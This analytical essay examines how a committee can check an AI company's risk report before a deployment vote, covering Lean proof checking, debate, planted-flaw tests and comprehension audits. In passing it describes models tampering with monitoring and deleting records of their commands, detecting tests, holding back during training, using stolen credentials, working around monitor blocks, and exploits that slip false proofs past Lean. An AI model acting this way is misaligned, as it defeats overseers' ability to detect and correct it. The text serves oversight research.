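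Reconstruction can also go wrong. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, examined case files from a trial of the diabetes drug Avandia and argued that the trial had missed heart problems among patients taking it. The FDA had the manufacturer pay for a new assessment by researchers at Duke University. The Duke results were close to the original ones, and in 2013 the agency lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. Marciniak's suspicion was reasonable, and the agency could resolve it only because the files still existed and a third group could read them.

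Access to the data also doesn't determine what an agency will do with it. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although its own statistical reviewer found the evidence insufficient. None of its outside advisers voted to accept the more favourable of the two large trials as primary evidence that the drug worked. The agency relied on the drug's effect on deposits in the brain, and thought this effect was reasonably likely to benefit patients. The FDA published the reviews, so the public could at least see the disagreement.

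Assessors at the European Medicines Agency, by contrast, long relied on the company's reports and tables and sent their questions back to the company. They could ask for patient-level data but seldom did. In September 2022 the agency began a pilot in which companies submitted such data with roughly ten applications. The agency described the early experience as favourable because assessors could answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company. With so few applications, the pilot could hardly show whether the data leads to better decisions. That would require cases in which only a reanalysis revealed that the company's analysis was wrong, and these may be rare.

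Europe's older practice did not lead to a failure like Horizon or the 737 MAX, which is evidence against the claim that regulators must always redo the work. But European patients had other protection, because the FDA also reviewed many of the same drugs.

### Who held the data, the skill and the power to refuse

In each failure, someone could have found the fault and someone could have refused approval, but they worked for different organisations or did not do their part.

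| | Had the data | Had the skill to judge it | Could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX (before the first crash) | Boeing | Boeing and the FAA | The FAA |
| Nimrod | BAE Systems and anyone who read its reports | BAE Systems and QinetiQ | The ministry's team |
| Horizon | Fujitsu and, on request, the Post Office | Fujitsu and outside experts | Judges and juries |
| US drug approval | The company and the FDA | The company and the FDA | The FDA |

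Drug approval is the only case in the table where one body independent of the applicant appears in all three columns, with the data, the skill to assess it and the power to refuse. Relying on other people's evidence did harm where no independent party had all three. Sending the test records to one outside group and seeking advice from another would therefore help the committee with the 40-page report little if it kept the vote itself, unless the people who can assess the records can also stop the deployment. An evaluator embedded in the company might supply the data and the skill, but the power to refuse would have to come from somewhere else.

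These four cases can't show how often relying on others' evidence does harm, because investigators write long reports about disasters but not about delegated certifications that go well, as they usually have in commercial aviation. The Aduhelm approval and the FAA's decision after the Lion Air crash show that an agency can have the data, the skill and the authority and still make a choice that many experts think is wrong. Having all three lets an agency catch an error but doesn't ensure that it will act on it.

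The comparison with AI is weakest on expertise, because in all four cases some people could have understood the evidence. Boeing's engineers knew how MCAS worked, and the computer experts found Horizon's bugs once they had the logs. No expert could explain in the same way why the committee's monitor marked a particular run as clean. If AI agents also designed the tests, there may be no engineer who knows why they chose those tests over others.

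The committee does have one advantage over the FDA, which can repeat a company's analysis but not a trial that took thousands of patients and several years. An AI company can run its model through 4,000 new tests in days, paying only for computing. An independent team could therefore redo the tests from scratch, provided it did not use the company's monitor, which would probably miss the same cases again.

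## Checking a result without redoing the work

Having an independent team rerun all 4,000 tests is the most laborious way to settle a doubt about the result. Some claims are far easier to check than to produce. To find the factors of 2,021 by hand, a person can divide it by each prime in turn until she succeeds at the fourteenth, 43. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, 43 by 47. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the number. For a well-chosen number of 600 digits, a laptop can do the multiplication in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer.

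The check also works no matter who or what supplies the answer. Even a liar or a machine that nobody understands has to produce two numbers whose product is 2,021, so the person checking doesn't need to judge the source's honesty or skill. The committee finds both qualities hard to judge in its AI systems.

However, one multiplication can only show that something exists. It can't show that 2,027 has no factors apart from 1 and itself, although that is true. Mathematicians have found fairly short proofs that a number is prime, but nobody has found short proofs for most claims about what an AI model will never do. Page 23 contains claims that something happened and claims that something didn't. A member can open three records to confirm that the model tampered with its monitoring at least 3 times, but three records can't show that it did so only 3 times, which is the part she would find reassuring.

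### Proofs that nobody can read in full

About fifty years ago, mathematicians began arguing about results they couldn't read through. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check them all, which took over 1,000 hours.

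In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the four-color theorem was relying partly on an experiment in which a machine had run a program and printed a result. He imagined Martians whose best mathematician, Simon, starts announcing results with proofs too long for anyone else to follow. Simon has been right so often that the Martians accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had much the same form. Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied that reading through an argument is only how people find out whether it is a proof. That seems right, but it leaves open what people should do when the proof is too long to read.

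Human reviewers can become too exhausted to finish checking a result. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* describes the 1998 proof by Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson that spheres cannot be packed more tightly than a greengrocer stacks oranges. After four years, the twelve referees said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct. From 2003 to 2014, Hales and many helpers rewrote it so that a computer could check every step. Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four-colour theorem by 2005.

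Tymoczko could still have called these checks experiments. But mathematicians could now rely on a general-purpose checker that other people had tried on many theorems, rather than a program that Appel and Haken had written for this one. Anyone who doubted the result could run the checker again, whereas Simon's admirers have no such way to check his results.

### How a proof assistant works

Software that checks proofs in this way is called a proof assistant. The most popular one is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. In Lean, a large outer program translates what people or AI systems write into a minimal logical language that spells out every step. A small core, the kernel, then checks each step against fixed rules and rejects any that doesn't follow. Since a mistake in the outer program shouldn't let a false proof past the kernel, users mainly have to trust the kernel, the computer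 it runs on and a few axioms.

Kernels have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. The disproof also passed an older version of an independent kernel, written in a different language, because of an unrelated bug. Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect less well against a system that searches for a false proof both will accept than against honest mistakes.

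*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrates a different weakness. It shows Lean displaying ticks beside a very short "proof" of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The trick used a mismatch between Lean's definition of a text operation and the compiled code that carried it out. The kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of the axioms behind the "proof" included an extra one, a sign that the result also relied on the compiler, but the ticks did not show this.

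*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude that the kernel or the proof is correct. The compiler could still have bugs, so Breitner also used AI to produce a version of the kernel in another programming language.

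### Four questions for the person checking

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has set out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. They appear in his blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Eight days later they had a spectacular test. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later:

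1. Is the formal statement the intended one? Alpöge used the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts in number theory had vetted.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. Does it prove that statement, and not one that merely looks similar? Two independent tools compared them and found a match.
4. Does it exploit a fault in Lean? Several kernels accepted the proof. One of them took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, Xataka reports.

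Nobody had to understand the proof to do any of this. Alpöge himself admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

Software can do most of the work on the last three questions, but people have to answer the first. A talk by de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, contains a small example. An AI system had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved this theorem about it for any data $d$ and compression level $\ell$:

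$$\text{size}(d) < 1024^3 \text{ bytes} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d,\ell)) = d$$

The theorem establishes that a user gets her data back intact, but only for files smaller than about a gigabyte. It doesn't establish that the compressed file is any smaller than the original, so a program that left every file unchanged could satisfy the same formula. The proof is correct, but a reader who took it to mean "zlib works" would be reading too much into it.

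### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations raised the question of meaning on a larger scale. The problem asks whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced around 130 billion tokens. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that computing the solution cost $6–10 million.

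Mathematicians accept the proof mainly because the Lean code compiled. Several told NPR that the 166-page paper was close to unreadable. In the Superinteressante interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that outsiders also ran the code through checkers they had built, and that it passed.

They have argued more about what the proof establishes. The official problem consists of four statements, labelled A to D. OpenAI claims C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and its result uses such a force. The result doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without one. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed the stronger result that it can. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that their proof depends on a numerical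 certificate they had not yet released.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, has to decide what counts as one. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled" and calls the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. About 45% of them, roughly 325, came with some Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the manuscripts without code because of a sign error. According to Xena, as of 12 November nobody had systematically asked the necessary questions about the manuscripts that have it. So mathematicians have good grounds for believing the Navier–Stokes result, but they don't yet have comparable grounds for most of the 722, even though OpenAI published them all.

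Many mathematicians feel cheated by a proof that teaches them nothing. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that the point had been "the human understanding behind it". A safety committee can be less demanding, because it mostly needs to know whether something is true. Mathematics has a precedent for checking a result without fully understanding it. Peter Scholze had some doubts about a difficult theorem of his, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it. A presentation from Lean (2026) notes that the team did so without fully understanding the proof.

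### Proving that a safeguard works

Lean can check claims about software in the same way, but de Moura recalls that proving a program correct used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so companies did it only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI is lowering that cost. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how AI systems proved properties of cryptographic code in production use, with Lean's kernel checking every proof.

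An AI company could do this for the software that surrounds its model. The committee might ask for a proof that no process running under the new model's account can change the stored records of the 4,000 runs. Even if the proof were a million lines long, the members would need to understand only the statement it proves and the definitions in that statement.

The members would need to understand what the theorem covers. If it covers only the model's own account, it would still be true if the model stole an administrator's password and changed the records from the administrator's account. This is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in the attack on Hugging Face. The members would want a theorem about every account that can write to the records, and an ordinary investigation of how the model might gain access to one.

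This method can't check most of the report, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as tampering, let alone what counts as safe.

### Debate before a weaker judge

For claims that resist formal definition, researchers have proposed letting one AI system attack another's argument in front of a judge who knows less than either. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In the version that matters here, it works like this:

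1. A person asks a question, and two AI systems defend opposing answers.
2. One system breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other picks the claim it considers weakest.
3. They repeat this with the disputed claim and ignore the rest.
4. When the remaining dispute is small enough, a person, or a model imitating one, decides who is right.
5. In training, the winner receives a reward, so both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins.

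Suppose one system claims that the monitor caught all the tampering in the 4,000 runs. Its opponent says the monitor missed run 2,317. The first system replies that the agent was only tidying up old files. The opponent points to the line where the agent deleted the record of its own command, so a committee member now has to judge only that line.

Debate offers a way to test claims that something doesn't exist. Nobody can show with one multiplication that 2,027 has no factors other than 1 and itself, but an opponent who disputes this has to name a factor, which anyone can check with one division. If a highly capable opponent who badly wants to win can't name one, that is evidence for the claim.

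Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the advantage more precise. A judge with limited time and a single adviser can check answers that come with a short proof, such as a pair of factors. These problems form a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, she can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes questions about who wins certain board games, where White needs a good move for every possible reply by Black. If she can also cross-examine the debaters, she can settle an even larger class of questions.

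A debate saves work by following a single path through the claims. If every claim depends on ten smaller ones, six levels deep, there are a million basic claims at the bottom. After six choices, the debate ends with a judgement on one of them. This works only if the opponent steers towards a false claim whenever there is one. Similarly, a single game of Go is evidence of which player is better only if both are competent.

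### What the safety case for debate assumes

The most detailed account of how a company might use debate is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute. It describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The argument that this is safe has four parts, each with its own assumptions.

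**The agent has become good at debating.** Training has to reach a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its approach. A model could prevent this by exploration hacking, which here means never trying certain strong counterarguments so that training never reinforces them. A developer would need evidence that the model isn't holding back, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get that evidence reliably.

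The claim that good debating means mostly honest answers needs the most support. True claims must be easier to defend than false ones, which may not hold for matters of research taste. Debaters must not be able to win by quietly changing a word's meaning between claims. Random errors by the human judges should cancel out over training, but shared biases would not, and a model that stands in for the judges must imitate them faithfully. Tiny changes in the probabilities that debaters assign to claims must not change the outcome.

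**The agent stays honest during deployment.** The company keeps debating the agent's work and retraining the agent, so that its behaviour doesn't get worse on new kinds of tasks.

**A few errors do no serious harm.** The sketch allows for a small fraction of wrong answers and relies on the closed data centre and regular resets to limit the damage.

Because of the last assumption, the committee cannot use this safety case for its own decision. A vote on whether to deploy is a single high-stakes judgement, and the sketch also excludes questions that involve values. Debate is better suited to the many small questions behind the report, such as whether a particular run involved tampering, where an occasional mistake would shift the count by one.

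Repeating a debate helps less than it seems to. In the sketch, a paper must pass several debates before the company uses it, but it will pass them all if the judge can't recognise its flaw, just as it would pass several reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes.

Buhl and colleagues don't think that anyone can currently make a strong safety argument along these lines, though they are hopeful about future research.

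### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debater can also win with an argument that both sides know is wrong. Quick tests can show that a 600-digit number has factors without revealing any of them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number has none, divides all the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. His opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but doesn't know which. She picks one, the judge finds nothing wrong with it, and the dishonest debater looks reliable.

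In this case she could ask the judge to run the quick test, but a critic of a safety argument seldom has such a test. She may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to point to the faulty step among hundreds. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called arguments like this "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after seeing people use them in practice debates. The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to check, because many honest arguments are long too.

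The sketch relies on a newer procedure meant to solve this problem. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the flaw. The scoring aims to make obfuscation a losing strategy. The procedure depends on the assumption about tiny changes in probability. Where that assumption fails, the procedure gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful to someone facing a deadline.

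### What the experiments found

Experiments up to 2024 suggest that debate helps mainly when the debaters have seen something the judge hasn't. In September 2024 Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates about stories that the judge, another language model, couldn't read. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a single adviser to be persuasive did not have this effect.

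Zachary Kenton and colleagues had published a broader test in July of that year, in which weaker language models judged stronger ones. Debate gave better results than a lone adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also did better than letting the judge answer unaided when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on mathematics, logic and other tasks where everyone had the same information.

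The largest gains appear in a study by Akbir Khan and colleagues from February 2024, which also used hidden stories. Human judges who heard a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had only the question. For model judges the figures were 76% and 48%. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, so the judges had some facts they could rely on. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which people debated, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that arguments of only one or two turns didn't help people.

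The models in these studies are old, and reading a story is not much like assessing a risk report. The results are still useful because debate helped people who hadn't read the source material, and the committee members haven't read the 4,000 records. The members may also lack the skill to judge whether a test was well designed, and the evidence that debate helps with that is much weaker.

### What could be checked in the risk report

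| Statement in the report | Cheap check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flagged 3 of 4,000 runs | Recount the flags with a short program | Whether the flags were right |
| Nobody has altered the records since the tests | Compare them with digital fingerprints taken at the time | Whether the records were complete to begin with |
| The model's account can't change the records | Machine-checked proof | Other accounts and stolen passwords |
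| The monitor missed no tampering | Debate, in which the opponent has to name a run | Tampering that neither debater recognises |
| The tests resemble real use | None that could confirm it | Most of the question |

All the other claims depend on the one in the last row, because a correct count from unrealistic tests is weak evidence of how the model will behave once the company deploys it. Lean can't check that claim, since nobody can define "resemble" precisely enough. Debate can help refute it. For example, an opponent might point out that every test used the same invented company name, which a member could confirm in a minute.

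Even if no opponent finds a difference between the test records and real ones, the members can't rule out that the model does. Pistillo and colleagues report that models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour in response, and that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. The company could mix test records with real ones and ask the new model to sort them. If the model succeeds, the tests are not realistic enough. If it fails, it may have been unable to tell them apart, or it may have answered wrongly on purpose.

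## Testing the chain with planted flaws, oral examinations and repeated samples

A company can test what the five members would do with a wrong report by deliberately putting errors in some of the reports it gives them, as the mammography researchers did with some of their suggestions. Checks on single claims can't show this, and neither can the members' past decisions, since nobody knows which of the proposals they approved were unsound.

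### Planting flaws

The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens and measures how often the staff spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues cite both as precedents for testing AI companies. They propose that a company plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout its agents' activity and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They also want companies to give flawed agent proposals to the people who make large go/no-go decisions, and to report how many of the proposals they override.

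These tests cover different parts of the chain. The committee's company could plant ten extra records among the 4,000, each showing a model that tampers with its monitoring when instructed to. Page 23 should then list 13 cases, and if it still lists 3, the ten were lost before the meeting. To test the committee members, the company would plant a flaw in the finished report, such as a safeguard that doesn't cover the account the model uses.

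Suppose the company plants 60 flaws and 12 get past everyone, a miss rate of 20%. With so few flaws, luck plays a part. Wilson's formula, a standard way of allowing for this, gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the chain misses 12 of 60 planted flaws, the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate runs from about 12% to 32%. Planting 240 flaws and missing 48 would narrow the interval to between 15% and 26%.

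The company should also record where each of the 12 got through. Perhaps the monitor missed 5, the second automated filter threw out 4, and staff read the other 3 and saw nothing wrong. Better staff training would not help with the first 9, because they never reached staff.

The share of flawed proposals that approvers override can mislead if reported alone, because a committee that refused everything would score 100%. To work out the committee's discriminating power, the company also needs the committee's approval rate for sound proposals. Even a small test can be informative. In the earlier example, committee A approved 90% of unsound proposals and committee B approved 30%. If a committee approves 3 of 10 planted proposals, the interval for its true rate runs from 11% to 60%. That is far too wide to estimate committee B's rate accurately, but it excludes committee A's 90%.

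Apollo Research tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors this way, by planting failures in real agent transcripts. As of 20 November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no comparable published test of either company's human reviewers. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

OpenAI may already have some of the data needed to test its human reviewers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months of monitoring tens of millions of coding sessions, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to the company's safety and security staff. Many of these came from internal red-teaming. OpenAI presumably knows which conversations it staged, so it could count how many of them the staff recognised as serious. The comparison it published tested the monitor instead, and showed that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees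 reported separately.

Regulators face a similar choice about the EU's rule on human oversight. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of testing compliance. An inspector with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. An inspector could instead watch overseers at work for a set time to see whether they detect errors and override bad outputs. The checklist is much cheaper, but committee A could meet every requirement on it.

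People behave differently when they think someone is testing them, and so do AI models. Pistillo and colleagues accept that planted flaws therefore probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. Planting flaws also makes errors more common, and people searching images miss fewer targets when targets are common. A company that plants flaws for one month measures a committee that is more alert than usual, but planting them all year has the benefit of keeping the members that alert. A member might then notice a real problem and assume it is the test. The company can guard against this by having members treat every flaw as real, while someone outside the committee holds a sealed list of the planted proposals and cancels any that win approval.

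A harder objection is that planted flaws only cover problems someone has thought of. If the company's staff don't regard a certain way of editing log files as tampering, they won't plant examples of it. One partial remedy is to study flaws that no one designed. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Alan Chan and others for companies to examine what review each defect had received when defects surface later. This evidence arrives late and omits defects that nobody has found. A bad result on planted flaws is therefore much more informative than a good one. If reviewers miss 20% of the flaws that colleagues could imagine, they probably miss a larger share of the rest.

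### From flag to repair

Catching a flaw helps only if someone acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a repair. Their example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent reached a chatbot outside the company's systems. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

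Nearly nine-tenths of the time passed after a person had started looking, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. Judging from OpenAI's public documents, reviewers are supposed to dismiss a flag quickly or pause the activity within 30 minutes. Some monitors can block an action, but they generally block only that action, and the agent can keep looking for a way around it.

The delays also grow when many flags arrive at once. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people reviewed 50 a week, as at Anthropic, reviewing them all would take almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a company would speed up in an emergency but doubt that this would be enough. Because a company under such pressure might let agents resolve flags themselves, Pistillo and colleagues want it to report those cases separately.

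The five members could use these numbers before they vote. The proposed deployment relies on safeguards, and if a safeguard takes three hours to stop an agent, the agent can do damage during that time. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that formats documents, but perhaps not for one that can change stored records.

### Examining the people behind the work

A reviewer can catch planted errors without being able to explain the system she is reviewing. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose test for the explanation, much as examiners question a doctoral student about her thesis. The process has six stages:

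1. Onboarding. Auditors with expert-level technical skills learn the company's architecture, methods and standards, as a new employee would.
2. Monitoring. They follow code changes, experiments and upcoming release decisions, and look for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. Selection. Within a fixed budget, they choose pieces of work to audit, some at random and some because the signs look bad. One piece might be a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe, even if hundreds of agent runs went into it.
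4. The audit. They prepare without telling the team, call a meeting at short notice, ask their questions and write a graded report.
5. Response. The team can appeal to a review board. If the grade stands, the company has to deal with the findings.
6. Strategic updates. The auditors report trends to the company's leadership and revise their grading rules.

The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. The team may use AI tools to find and display its work but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors want to know what people understood when they did the work, so the team must get too little notice to cram. Different people may answer questions about different aspects of the work, and the auditors expect more depth on the design and the process than on the findings.

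A team can pass, pass on the condition that it fills a lesser gap by a deadline, or fail. If it fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the team's work, including internal releases, until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and must roll back the affected releases. Nobody faces discipline for a poor answer. If the team behind the committee's monitor failed, the members would have no deployment to vote on until the team passed, because the deployment relies on the monitor.

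Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, five people have built a tool that tries out training configurations and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team lead explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, he says the tool leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the tool fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails.

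In the other case, a benchmark suite showed an odd six-point swing on one test. The engineer ran it again, got normal numbers and reported those. The engineer can list plausible causes but can't justify leaving out the first run, and never entered the anomaly in the bug tracker. The team still passes, because Bodkin and colleagues want to grade understanding separately from scientific judgement, partly so that people have no reason to hide their mistakes.

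That rule is sensible for an audit, but the committee would need to know about it. If the team behind page 23 passed, the committee would learn that the team could explain how it arrived at 3 cases, but not whether 3 was the right number.

### Signs that reviewers are paying less attention

Bodkin and colleagues found the decline in review comments in the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before tools that write whole changes by themselves were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code.

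The share of changes that another person reviewed held at about 80% for changes with no detected AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the 2024 rate for these changes, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use. For the few accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share that people reviewed fell from about half to less than 30%.

The figures are consistent with the worry that review continues as a formality, but they have other explanations. The line count includes automatically generated files, which nobody would comment on. Many tools also leave no trace, so the changes without detected AI use certainly include some that AI wrote. Public projects may also differ from those inside an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues treat such measures as hints about where to audit.

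### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share $f$ of the company's work would fail an audit. A piece chosen at random passes with probability $1-f$, and $n$ independent pieces all pass with probability $(1-f)^n$. To have a chance of at least $d$ of finding one failure, the auditors need $1-(1-f)^n\ge d$, which gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-d)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

rounded up. With $f=0.25$ and $d=0.99$, this is 4.605/0.288, or just over 16, so they need 17 audits.

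| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Bodkin and colleagues recommend auditing on this scale because they want to detect a widespread loss of understanding, which 17 audits a quarter would probably reveal. If all 17 teams passed, the company could be 95% confident that less than about 16% of its work would fail an audit. But it would have learned very little about whether one crucial piece of work would fail.

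Finding rare failures this way would take too much time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding. At that rate, 4,603 audits would take one auditor about a century. To find rare failures, auditors instead have to select work that looks risky or matters most.

The formula also assumes that the auditor never passes a team that should fail. If she recognises only half of such teams, the effective failure rate halves, and she needs 35 audits instead of 17. The formula assumes independent pieces of work too, but if she saves time by taking five pieces from one team, they will tend to pass or fail together.

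No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues point out that if a pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the gaps. Planted flaws might help here too. The company could send in a few people who had spent one day studying another team's project and see whether the auditors failed them.

### A minimum for the person who signs

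Bodkin and colleagues would examine the team that did the work and leave out the people who approve it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard that could apply to both. Their "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" is the least a person must understand about a task for her oversight of it to mean anything. Below the threshold, she can still approve things but can't govern them. It consists of three abilities, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another:

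- verification, or finding unsupported steps and contradictions in fluent output
- reconstruction, or rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure when the system fails
- boundary awareness, or recognising when to stop and refer the matter to someone else

Tests of these abilities have to take place without AI help. Lin and colleagues suggest giving doctors patient charts with errors inserted, and giving software engineers planted bugs to diagnose. A committee member could get last year's risk report with one argument altered, and have an afternoon to find the change.

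Lin and colleagues give no number for the threshold and no data from which to estimate it. They argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly, because AI makes up for a person's lost understanding until something unusual happens. That is plausible, but they don't test it. How much the second ability demands is also unclear. They say that the threshold doesn't require people to reconstruct the full reasoning, but also that oversight depends on a person being able to replicate it when the system is unavailable. None of the five members could replicate 4,000 test runs. A milder reading would suit them better. Under that reading, a member has to be able to state the main assumptions and trade-offs from memory and say which of them, if false, would change her vote.

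When someone can't reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues would have the organisation redesign the work, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone who can. They object to keeping the person in place mainly as someone to blame.

### Parts, wholes and what nobody understands

Each member of a team may be able to explain her own part while nobody can explain how the parts interact. The FAA was in this position with MCAS. The audits are vulnerable to the same problem because different people may answer different questions. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that an organisation's stored answers are only a resource, and that collective understanding also requires usable connections between those answers and what people are able to do.

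Auditors can respond by choosing a larger piece of work. Bodkin and colleagues define a piece by its purpose, so the whole safety case for the committee's model could count as one. The auditors could then ask a question that no single specialist can answer, such as how the final recommendation would change if the monitor missed half of all edits to log files. If five experts have to work that out for the first time in the meeting, nobody understood the whole case when the company wrote the report.

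Larger questions don't help with the model's internals, which the audits exempt. A team might be able to explain every decision it made in training and still not know why the model tampered with its monitoring in three runs. Bodkin and colleagues leave that risk to other safeguards, so the committee has to look elsewhere for evidence about it.

A company can plant the flaw in the model itself to get some evidence of whether the chain works. It would train a model to misbehave, keep it contained, put it through the normal tests and see whether the resulting report leads the committee to refuse approval. Anthropic has trained one such model, "Hacker-Opus". Pistillo and colleagues cite it as an example of misaligned models that standard alignment tests failed to tell from production models. A committee with only those results would have had no grounds for approving a production model and refusing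 Hacker-Opus. A model that developed hidden aims by accident might behave differently from one trained to have them, so it would prove less if the chain passed this test than if it failed.

### Running a sample again

A team may understand its analysis and still have made a mistake in it. An independent team can look for such mistakes by redoing randomly chosen analyses from the raw data, as the FDA's statisticians do with drug trials.

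Suppose the 40 pages draw on 200 analyses, of which 10 are wrong. The formula gives 45 reruns for a 90% chance of including at least one wrong analysis. Because the team never picks the same analysis twice, 41 are enough. But if the count on page 23 is the only mistake, 41 reruns have about a 20% chance of including it. The team should therefore rerun the few analyses that would change the decision if wrong, plus a random sample of the others.

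The same limit applies to individual records. For a 99% chance of finding an error that affects one record in 1,000, the formula gives a sample of about 4,600 records, more than the company has. If 4 of the company's 4,000 records were wrong, the team would actually have to read about 2,700 of them for the same chance.

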